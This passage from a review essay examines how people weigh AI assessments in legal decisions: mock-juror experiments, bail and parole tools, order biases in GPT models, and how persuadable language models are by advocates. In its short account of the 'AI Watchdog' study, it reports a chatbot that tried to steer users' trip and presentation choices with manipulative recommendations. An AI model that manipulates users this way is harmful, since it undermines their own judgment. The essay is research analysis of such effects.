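| Kokje and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 12% | 62% | 72% |

In the face-matching experiment, judging first left people worse off when the AI was wrong, even though they mostly stood by their right answers. This happened because they saw the AI's answer only after giving their own. With only two possible answers, a wrong AI disagreed only with people who were right, so in this condition it could only lower accuracy. In about 26 percent of these cases, people had already made the same mistake as the AI and got no warning. In the rest, they had been right, and they switched to the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time.

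Kokje and colleagues point out that judging the case first looks better if one excludes cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake. This comparison is unfair because it removes those mistakes from one condition and leaves similar ones in the other.

A correct AI had the reverse effect, since it disagreed only with people who were wrong. When the AI was correct, accuracy was about 96 percent when people judged first and 94 percent when they saw its answer immediately. Overall accuracy was similar, at 93.2 and 92.3 percent, because the AI was nearly always right. Each person saw only about three wrong answers per condition, so the figures for a wrong AI are based on little data.

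The contrast between the trainee teachers and the mock jurors is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, since the 16-point advantage that Yan found is within the range compatible with Experiment 1, but it is well outside the range for Experiment 2. The trainees also had to choose both a plan and a reason, which may have given them something to defend when the AI disagreed. They had no "medium" answer to fall back on. After seeing the recommendation, they entered their own final answer, whereas the mock jurors had to confirm or modify the AI's. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

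Experts can also be swayed after judging alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI advice, the measure of influence was how far people moved from their first assessment towards the AI's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

On average, the experts moved about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's answer (a weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer). They moved towards the AI whether its advice would improve their first assessment or make it worse, and time pressure seemed to make them move further.

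The study calls this pull an anchoring effect, but "advice-taking" is probably a better term, because the AI's answer was not the first value these experts had in mind. Changing the order can prevent anchoring, but it can't stop people from taking bad advice. This explains how judging first could work as intended in Experiment 1 and still leave the final decisions almost as inaccurate.

### Does having to commit make people think harder?

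The other argument for judging first was that it would make people more analytical, but none of these experiments measured that directly. Yan lists three possible explanations but did not test them: closer attention to the evidence, a clearer standard of comparison, and simple commitment to one's own answer.

A different kind of forcing failed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), where 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without protection, people followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, which should have made them think harder, they did not follow the recommendations detectably less often than people who got no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected,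 and nobody judged first. Still, the result suggests that extra effort can be wasted, or can even distract people from what they should be examining.

Letting people decide whether to see the advice didn't solve the problem either. In another face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and did for about a quarter of the pairs. They were no more accurate overall than when the answer always appeared. They tended to ask when they were unsure, and then followed the AI more readily.

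*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. An official with a long list of cases could satisfy a judge-first rule by entering "medium" every time and then reading the AI's assessment. She would then have no considered judgment of her own to compare with the AI's.

### An early judgment can distort a later one

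Asking people for a judgment may also change what they think of the evidence that follows. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues tested this in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), a study in Poland that did not involve AI. The participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people with no legal background. Each read summaries of six real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

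Every summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. The researchers varied which half came first. They also varied whether participants rated guilt only at the end or once after the first half and again at the end. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, a study that gave the same cases to language models, report the human participants' average final ratings:

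| Order of the evidence | Rated only at the end | Also rated halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 4.54 | 4.00 |
| Exonerating, then incriminating | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| Difference | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Defendants seemed guiltier when the incriminating half came last. This is a recency effect, in which the latest information counts for more than it should. On the usual account of rational belief, the order of two pieces of evidence makes no difference:

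$$P(G \mid E_1, E_2) = P(G \mid E_2, E_1)$$

where *G* is guilt and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two halves of the evidence.

The halfway rating roughly doubled the effect, from 0.84 to 1.77 points. After reading the exonerating half, people who had already rated a defendant on the incriminating half thought him less guilty than people who had read the same pages without rating him halfway. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias (*p* = 0.004). They had predicted it from a theory that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but not its physics, to describe how answering a question changes a person's state of mind. A simpler possible explanation is contrast, since evidence of innocence may seem more striking to someone who has just rated the defendant's guilt.

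The study found no reliable evidence that the legal professionals were less prone to either bias than laypeople, but this doesn't show that all the groups were equally prone. Reversing the evidence moved laypeople's ratings by about 1.9 points on the ten-point scale, judges' by 1.3, prosecutors' by 1.1 and defence lawyers' by 0.7. The test for a difference between groups was not far from significant (*p* = 0.073), and with only 18 prosecutors and 22 defence lawyers, the study could easily have missed a real one.

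The participants also worked through paper booklets on their own, mostly at home as far as the researchers knew, so nobody could check that they read the halves in order. Psychology students who read the same cases under supervision showed both biases at first. When they judged slightly altered versions three weeks later, only the recency effect remained, and many recognised the cases.

Other studies suggest that early judgments can make people stubborn instead. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave more judgments along the way were less likely to change their initial belief about a suspect, and another in which mock jurors with a tentative verdict read new evidence as supporting it. Stubbornness would protect a mock juror from a wrong AI, but a tendency to overreact to new information would be harmful, because the AI's assessment comes next. If the AI were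 correct, these effects would be reversed.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI's opinion triggers the Evaluation Bias as new evidence does, but Experiment 1 offers a partial check. At the confirm-or-modify step, both groups had read the same kind of file and had the wrong assessment in front of them, but only the judgment-first group had already judged the case. If judging first had made people overreact to the AI, that group should have been less accurate. Instead, it was 9 points more accurate. That gap could be due to chance, but it makes a large overreaction unlikely.

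## What makes people give an AI's opinion more or less weight?

The mock jurors in Agudo and colleagues' experiments knew almost nothing about the AI except its conclusion. Other researchers have varied the AI's stated accuracy, its explanations and whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but mostly in experiments on sentencing, parole and lie detection rather than guilt.

### When a judge and an AI disagree

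*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments in Japan, where professional judges and citizens decide verdicts and sentences together. Participants read a short murder case and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They were given advice from a judge and an AI. One recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence, and the researchers varied at random which was which. Participants were told that the judge was a veteran, that the AI had learned from a great deal of case law, and that both had the same information about the defendant.

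Watamura and colleagues also varied the facts. In Experiment 1, a woman strangled her sleeping husband, either to escape his regular violence or because she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In Experiment 2, a man killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented pressure to leave the house. The researchers expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating facts, since people tend to think an AI can't understand such things.

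The mitigating facts made sentences much milder, but which adviser recommended prison made little difference. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the public data and estimated both effects, adjusting for age and sex. The table shows 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets, and a positive source effect means people chose harsher sentences when the prison recommendation came from the judge.

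| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 787 | 860 |
| Effect of mitigating facts, in points | −1.76 (−2.08 to −1.45) | −2.37 (−2.64 to −2.09) |
| Source effect, in points | 0.04 (−0.28 to 0.35) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.04) |
| Source effect, in standard deviations | 0.015 | −0.102 |
| Equivalence test, *p* | 0.003 | 0.051 |

A source effect that is not significant could still be real, because a study can easily miss a small difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter in either direction. Xie set the smallest difference that would matter at 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than half a point on the eight-point scale. Experiment 1 passed the test, so any preference for the judge or the AI was probably smaller than that.

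Experiment 2 narrowly failed the equivalence test, which requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Xie's figures imply an interval from about −0.201 to −0.003. If participants had a preference, it was a slight one for the AI.

Watamura and colleagues excluded about half of their participants (948 of 1,735 in the first experiment and 871 of 1,731 in the second) for getting at least one of three questions about the case wrong. The exclusions could have hidden a preference, since people who read a case carefully may depend less on advisers. But Xie found no significant effect of the advice's source in the full samples either.

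### Equal influence or none?

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI. Their experiments can't show this, because people may have ignored both. Suppose that a participant would answer *b* without advice, that the judge's recommendation moves her *j* points towards it, and that the AI's moves her *a* points. Her answers in the two conditions are then

$$\text{judge recommends prison: } b + j - a, \qquad \text{AI recommends prison: } b - j + a$$

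and the difference between them is

$$2(j - a)$$

The experiments compare how much two advisers influence a juror, without measuring whether either influences her at all. The difference between their effects is zero if each adviser moves her by two points, but also if neither moves her.

Besides a group without advice, the researchers would need groups that heard from only one adviser, or from two who agreed. If the judge and the AI had equal influence, their opposing advice would cancel out, and people who heard both would give the same answer, *b*, as people who heard neither, however strong that influence was.

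People may also use advice differently when their advisers openly disagree. A participant who sees a judge and an AI contradict each other can't follow both, which may encourage her to rely on the facts, but a mock juror who sees only an AI assessment doesn't get that encouragement. The experiments also took guilt as given and asked what sentence to impose, a question with no established correct answer, so they can't show how people respond to an AI that is wrong.

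Hayashi and colleagues showed mock jurors a sentence proposed by a robotic or human expert, along with material on similar cases. Participants tended to agree with either expert's material when it was adequate. Watamura and colleagues describe a robbery-homicide experiment by Hayashi's group in which people followed both kinds of expert, but followed the human ones more when the decision was more crucial and they wanted a heavier sentence. People may therefore accept an AI's advice in general but prefer a human's support for a severe punishment.

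### Disapproving of the AI but deciding the same way

People can object to an AI tool without giving its conclusions less weight. In a master's thesis, *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments*, Fine (2021) compared machine-learning tools with human experts in two mock-trial studies. In the first, 361 Americans read about a man whom a jury had convicted of setting fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist had scanned the man's brain and reported a high or low risk of reoffending, based on either his own expertise or a machine-learning algorithm.

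On nine-point scales, participants rated the algorithm less ethical than the expert's judgment (3.75 vs. 4.48) and were less willing to see courts use it (3.75 vs. 4.24). But they recommended about the same punishment in both cases.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the recommended punishment also did not differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk reports (*p* = 0.310). If the report's conclusion had little effect on the punishment, its source could hardly affect it either.

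Participants' own estimates of whether the man would reoffend are more informative. They averaged 7.05 after a high-risk report and 6.31 after a low-risk one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. So the reports influenced people, and the effect did not differ significantly between the expert and the algorithm (*p* = 0.245). The Japanese experiments could not measure a source's influence this way, by comparing responses to opposite conclusions from the same source.

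The expert did have more influence on one question, which asked how much control the man had over his actions. Participants rated him as more in control when the expert called him a low risk (7.53) than a high risk (6.65), while the algorithm's conclusion made no significant difference. But Fine ran seven tests on each of nine ratings, so we would expect about three significant results by chance alone.

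The report's conclusion affected whether participants believed it much more than its source did. They rated its accuracy at 5.37 when it called the man a high risk and 3.69 when it called him a low risk, a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Ratings did not differ significantly between the expert's report and the algorithm's. Participants had read about the arson and the man's criminal record, and most of them probably already thought he was dangerous, so they had reason to doubt a report that called him a low risk.

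In the second study, 447 people made bail decisions in three cases. One case came with an assessment by a forensic psychologist, one with an assessment from a standardised checklist and one with an assessment from a machine-learning program. Fine told participants that all three methods were 90 percent accurate, and every assessment rated the defendant as generally low risk. Participants said they would recommend the psychologist most strongly, with an average rating of 72, compared with 64 for the checklist and 54 for the program. Their choices between release without bail, bail and jail were nearly identical across the methods, and so were their estimates of the defendant's chance of appearing in court (56 to 57 percent).

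Since all the assessments reached the same conclusion, this study doesn't show whether anyone used them. Fine also notes that even the machine-learning versions involved a human, the neuroscientist in the first study and a judge in the second. People might react differently to a program working alone. Still, public opinion of AI in court seems to be a poor predictor of how much an AI would influence a verdict.

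### Does it help to know how accurate the AI is?

In their lie-detection experiment, Loconte and colleagues told some participants that the AI was right 54 percent of the time and others that it was right 89 percent of the time. In each case, the AI was right about as often as participants were told. The table shows participants' average answers (100 means certainly true), estimated from the reported distances between their answers and the AI's. The last row shows how far apart the answers would have been if participants had relied on the AI's accuracy alone.

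| | AI right 54% of the time | AI right 89% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer after "lie" | 47 | 42 |
| Average answer after "truth" | 67 | 72 |
| Actual difference | 20 | 30 |
| Difference the accuracy would justify | 8 | 78 |

The last row assumes that participants couldn't tell true statements from false ones by themselves. This is roughly right, since most people detect lies barely better than chance. If an AI is right 54 percent of the time, a statement it calls true has about a 54 percent chance of being true, and one it calls a lie has about a 46 percent chance. For the more accurate AI, the figures are 89 and 11 percent.

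Participants gave the more accurate AI more weight, but the difference was much too small. They relied too much on an AI that was little better than chance and too little on one that was usually right. The figures are rough, because participants may not have treated the slider as a probability scale, but the mismatch between weight and accuracy is large.

Information about an AI's accuracy probably matters most when it differs greatly from what people would otherwise assume. That may be why it made little difference in Kovach and colleagues' face experiment, where people who weren't told the AI's accuracy already guessed it fairly well.

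Loconte and colleagues measured how well answers separated true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored 0.76, so they did worse by overruling it than they would have by following it. With the less accurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, which was not a significant difference. The study does not report separate results for the AI's wrong judgments.

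### Do people reject a confident AI?

The AI's slider also showed its confidence in each judgment. Participants' answers were further from the AI's when the AI was more confident, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations.

However, a confident AI gives an extreme rating, which leaves more room for people to differ from it. Suppose a participant would answer 57 without help and always moves 40 percent of the way towards the AI:

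| AI's rating | Her answer | Distance from the AI | Shift towards the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (an unsure "lie") | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 (a confident "lie") | 36 | 31 | 21 |

She gives the AI the same weight both times, but the confident accusation moves her four times as far. By Loconte and colleagues' measure, though, she appears to reject that accusation. To find out whether confidence makes an AI more or less persuasive, researchers would need to know what participants would have answered without the AI.

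Confidence in one's own ability may also matter. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to give answers further from its ratings (a correlation of 0.34). Their self-confidence may have made them resist the AI's ratings, but they may also have thought less of the AI because they had disagreed with it.

### Warning people that the AI may be biased

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested charts that supposedly showed how strongly an AI was biased for or against an ethnic group. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from real Florida records. A decision counted as accurate if the participant denied parole to someone who had reoffended or granted it to someone who had not. Each participant judged 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with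 both a recommendation and a chart. The AI was right exactly half the time and the charts were random, so neither gave useful information.

Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.305). Overall accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions, which might suggest that the AI did no harm.

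Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong gives a different picture. Daish and colleagues do not do this, but their figures allow it. Let *r* be accuracy when the AI was right and *w* accuracy when it was wrong. Since each kind made up half the cases, and agreeing with a wrong AI means being wrong, the figures without the chart give

$$\frac{r + w}{2} = 0.594, \qquad \frac{r + (1 - w)}{2} = 0.589$$

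Solving these equations, and the matching pair for the cases with a chart, gives the following accuracy rates:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation only | 68% | 51% |
| AI recommendation and chart | 66% | 53% |

People working alone were 60 percent accurate. A correct recommendation raised accuracy by about 8 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 10. The benefit and harm were similar because these cases, unlike those in Agudo and colleagues' Experiment 2, were hard enough to leave people room to improve. The chart may have weakened the AI's influence slightly, but it couldn't help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

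The title's claim that the charts improved fairness is doubtful. Daish and colleagues calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The average difference was 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. But people made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions, respectively, and luck has a larger effect on small samples. People who treated both groups identically and were right 60 percent of the time would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance.

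The apparent improvement is therefore about as large as one would expect from asking more questions. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but that finding is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving everyone the same number of cases in each condition would have avoided the problem.

### Does the defendant's race matter?

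A measure that ignores direction also can't show whether people follow an AI more readily when it recommends against a Black defendant. In a 2019 experiment on pretrial risk assessment, Green and Chen found that a risk tool led people to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones. If people weigh advice differently depending on the defendant's race, a tool could make the same number of mistakes about both groups and still lead to unequal decisions.

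Researchers could test this for guilt judgments by giving mock jurors identical case files and AI assessments, varying only the defendant's apparent race. They could compare how much the same assessment changes jurors' ratings for defendants of each race. Agudo and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this happens because their case files identified defendants only by initials.

### Does it matter how the AI puts it?

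Language models can easily present the same conclusion in different tones. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) had 215 people rate ten defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The AI's explanations were neutral, formal, authoritative, casual or humorous in tone. One humorous explanation described a 51-year-old as "more into knitting than committing crimes". Participants rated each defendant first without the AI, then after seeing its score with a neutral explanation, and finally after seeing the same score and reasons in one of the five tones, chosen at random.

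The tone had no detectable effect on how much people changed their risk ratings (*p* = 0.95). It did affect how confident they felt (*p* = 0.042), although no two tones differed significantly from each other. Among those who noticed the change and gave a relevant answer, 55 said it had affected their decisions and 59 said it had not. Some found an informal tone easier to understand, while others thought it inappropriate for such a serious subject.

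Tone did matter in another of their experiments, in which 338 people read AI-generated arguments on controversial topics such as school uniforms. The humorous version changed people's agreement differently from the neutral, formal and authoritative versions. Tone may matter less with a risk score, because people can respond to the number and ignore the wording.

The experiment on defendants was also a weak test of tone. By the time the tone changed, participants had already rated the same person twice and seen the AI's score, so they had little reason to reconsider. A mock juror who gets the AI's opinion in an authoritative tone from the start might react differently.

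Okoso and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong advice, so their results don't show whether an authoritative tone makes people more likely to accept a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same wrong assessment of guilt in different tones, with each juror seeing only one version.

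## Do the results carry over to real courts and real AI systems?

The officials who use RisCanvi in Catalan prisons, the obvious comparison for the mock jurors, seem to agree with the tool almost always. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, puts agreement at 95 percent or more in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. That is consistent with the 3.2 percent disagreement rate that Agudo and colleagues cite.

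The Catalan figures can't be compared directly with the apparently much lower compliance in Experiment 1, because they cover every case, including those where the tool is right. Prison staff also help to produce the result they review. They interview each inmate at least every six months and score up to 43 risk factors, and the program turns the scores into a low, medium or high risk level. About 100 "validators" then check whether that level fits the information entered, so those who have just read worrying scores will rarely be surprised by a high risk level.

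Given RisCanvi's record, one might still expect officials to disagree with it more often. In official data from 2014, 77 percent of the inmates who later reoffended had been rated medium or high risk, and 57 percent of those who did not reoffend had been rated low risk. Of all the inmates rated medium or high risk, 82 percent did not reoffend. (AlgorithmWatch words the 77 percent figure differently, but only this reading fits the 82 percent figure.) These figures imply that the rating and the outcome conflicted for about 410 of every 1,000 inmates. Officials who change 5 percent of the ratings can correct at most 50 of those 410.

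However, many of the 410 ratings may have been reasonable. If someone with a 20 percent risk of reoffending stays out of trouble, that doesn't prove the "medium" rating was wrong, and the officials could not have known the outcome.

Agreement rates also leave out people without a risk assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. In the laboratory, by contrast, participants see an assessment in every case.

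### Why agreement can't show over-reliance

Two officials can agree with a tool equally often but differ in how many cases they get right. Suppose each decides 100 cases with a tool that is right in 75 of them, and each overrules it 25 times, so both agree with it 75 percent of the time. If the first overrules it only when it is wrong and the second only when it is right, the first gets all 100 cases right and the second gets 50.

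People over-rely on a tool when following it leads them to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. To measure this, researchers need to know what officials would have decided without the tool and which decisions were mistakes. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how officials decided without the tool and provides some evidence about which decisions were mistakes. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person's risk from age and criminal history. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. Officials received the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings.

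*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in that paper.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
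| Judge released without payment when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

By the trial's own counts, judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when they saw it and 70 percent when they did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70 percent as the rate for judges who saw it. If the decisions and recommendations had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 57 percent of the time, because both favoured release in most cases.

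The recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2 to 10), eliminating a little under a fifth of the disagreements that would have occurred without it. As in Experiment 2, this influence is not visible in the overall average. Cash bail became more common when the tool recommended it and less common when it did not, so the total hardly changed.

### Did the recommendations cause mistakes?

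Researchers can observe a judge's mistake in a bail decision when someone released without payment misses court or commits a crime, but not when the judge demands bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it.

Random assignment gets around this problem, because about the same share of people in both groups would cause no trouble if released without payment. These people either get released or face unnecessary bail. If *R* is the share of cases in which a person is released without payment and causes no trouble, and *B* is the share with unnecessary bail, then *R* + *B* is about the same in both groups, and

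$$B_{\text{shown}} - B_{\text{hidden}} = R_{\text{hidden}} - R_{\text{shown}}$$

Researchers can observe *R*, so they can calculate how much the recommendation changed unnecessary bail without knowing how common it was.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. The results were similar when they looked separately at cases where the tool recommended bail and cases where it recommended release. This is close to a direct test of over-reliance in a real court, and it found no clear sign of over-reliance. The data were interim, though, and covered only about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

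The final results point the same way. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without payment fell from 58 to 45 percent. But the tool did not significantly change new criminal activity (28 percent of people in the group with the tool, compared with 27 percent in the other group), time in jail or racial disparities.

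Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to pay bail.

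If the first explanation is right, the absence of extra mistakes is little evidence of how well the officials judged the advice. Shifting decisions towards a nearly uninformative recommendation makes them neither much better nor much worse on average, even if people do it uncritically. The shift still matters to someone who has to come up with several hundred dollars because of a score.

### How far does the evidence from judges go?

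Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time, when it should have grown if judges were gradually handing over their decisions. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. It found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted the tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

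The first conclusion is well supported for American risk tools, which supply most of the evidence. The second is weaker because it rests partly on how often judges overrule the tools, which doesn't show whether they do so in the right cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues in which only some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating features. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

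Judges may resist a tool partly because they have information it lacks. They can see the defendant, read the police report and hear from both lawyers, while the tool has only a few recorded facts. The mock jurors had only a handful of statements and no reason to think they had more information than the AI. Legal training alone is unlikely to explain the difference between judges and mock jurors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which professional judges were prone to anchoring and other biases, and the Polish study of evidence order found no reliable sign that legal professionals were less biased than laypeople.

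A tool can also influence a judge through other people. In Dane County, the prosecution and defence received the recommendation too, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but in fact relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a prosecutor adopts an AI's view, a judge may follow it without ever seeing the AI's output. Mock-jury experiments can't detect this indirect influence because they show the assessment directly to the person deciding.

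### What might a jury do with an AI assessment?

None of the experiments described so far let a jury discuss an AI assessment. Simple arithmetic suggests that a majority vote could suppress an AI's mistake if few jurors find it convincing, but magnify it if most do. In Experiment 1, 20 percent of the AI-first group gave the AI's wrong answer when they could confirm or modify it. If each of 12 jurors independently had a 20 percent chance of accepting a false accusation, a majority would accept it in only about 0.4 percent of juries. If each had a 60 percent chance, a majority would accept it in about 67 percent of juries.

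Real jurors also discuss the case, and they may misremember what they have heard. Xie reanalysed data from 275 mock jurors who read a transcript of a sexual assault trial and then discussed it by text with two computer scripts posing as fellow jurors. The scripts introduced four false details. In the transcript, for example, the complainant and defendant had known each other for four weeks. In one condition both scripts gave this as two weeks, which favoured the prosecution, and in another both gave it as six, which favoured the defence. In a third condition the scripts contradicted each other.

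Participants later said whether each detail had come from the trial, the discussion, both or neither. They wrongly attributed 27 percent of the false details to the trial when the details favoured the prosecution, 13 percent when they favoured the defence, and 16 percent when the scripts disagreed.

The false details had no clear effect on what participants thought of the case. Xie combined the changes in their ratings of guilt and of the complainant's credibility, and the pro-prosecution and pro-defence conditions differed by 0.03 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.24 to 0.29). This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, because false details pushing people in opposite directions should have produced a gap twice as large as either shift alone.

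An AI's conclusion might have more effect than a minor detail such as how many weeks two people had known each other, because "high probability of guilt" answers the question the jury has to decide. The comparison is more worrying for an AI that describes the evidence. If it misstates what a witness said and one juror repeats the mistake, others may later remember it as testimony, and an instruction to disregard the AI would then come too late.

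### Language models make mistakes of their own

A language model can explain its conclusion, whereas the fictitious AI gave only a label. Its mistakes also follow patterns. Bessis and colleagues gave the six Polish cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and collected 720 final guilt ratings from each under instructions like those given to the human participants. The table shows how much higher the average rating was, on the 1-to-10 scale, when the incriminating half of the evidence came last.

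| | Rated only at the end | Also rated halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Like people, both models gave too much weight to whatever they read last, though the effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2. GPT-4o also had a bias that the human participants did not share. Giving a rating halfway through the evidence raised its final guilt ratings by 0.70 or 1.27 points, depending on which half came first. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of evidence order by about a third of a point, but none of the instructions Bessis and colleagues tried reliably removed the biases.

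GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may be even less sensitive to order, but they can still have other biases. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) reports a rerun of an earlier mock-jury experiment with three models in place of people. Like the human jurors, the models were biased against white defendants and rated guilt as more likely when there were several allegations. Unlike the human jurors, they also rated guilt as more likely when the complainant had reported the offence sooner.

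The models also gave higher guilt ratings than people (63.6 compared with 58.8 on average) but voted guilty much less often (21 compared with 49 percent), so their threshold for conviction seems to have been higher. A court that used such a model would have to choose whether to show jurors its rating or its verdict. A juror who saw a rating of "64 percent" might take it as support for conviction, even though the same model would often vote to acquit.

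Language models can also err mainly toward harshness. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the same information about each arrested person that the Public Safety Assessment used. Llama 3's recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

### Mistakes that people and AI share

People usually notice an AI's mistake because they have reached a different conclusion themselves. If they make the same mistake, nothing alerts them, and the AI's agreement may make them more confident.

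Suppose a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probabilities *h* and *m*. The chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = hm + \rho\sqrt{h(1-h)\,m(1-m)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and, when *h* equals *m*, 1 if they always make the same ones. The table assumes that each is wrong 20 percent of the time.

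| Correlation between mistakes | Both wrong | AI's mistakes that the person would spot | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The person and the AI are equally accurate in every row, but the person catches fewer of the AI's mistakes as their mistakes overlap more. They also agree more often, which is another reason not to treat agreement as a sign that supervision works.

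In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, the AI contradicted statements that almost everyone read the same way, so its mistakes were very easy to notice. A capable language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and its errors would tend to fall in difficult cases or in cases where the file also misleads people. The experiments may therefore overstate how often a modern system would be wrong in a clear case, and understate how often people would accept its mistakes in a difficult one.

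### Could a skilled lawyer mislead both?

A person and an AI can make the same mistake because the same argument persuaded them both. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of the advocates affects the decisions of a language model acting as judge. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. For each decision, one of 20 model configurations read two opposing arguments written by different models and chose who should win.

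Each advocate model argued for either side at random. If the arguments made no difference, each would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured persuadability as the distance from an even split. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* contests, it is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If an advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 0.25. The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average across all pairs, depending on which model judged. In the most unequal pairings, it won 63 to just over 90 percent of the time.

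The study's questions were disputed points of law with no agreed right answer, so the results don't show how often a good advocate could persuade an AI to misjudge someone's guilt. A judge should also respond to good arguments to some extent. A low persuadability score doesn't prove that a model judges well, since a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one would also appear hard to persuade. Still, the study shows that a language model's answer can depend heavily on who wrote the submissions. In a criminal court, the AI's mistakes might favour the side with the better lawyer, and the judge or jury would have heard the same persuasive case.

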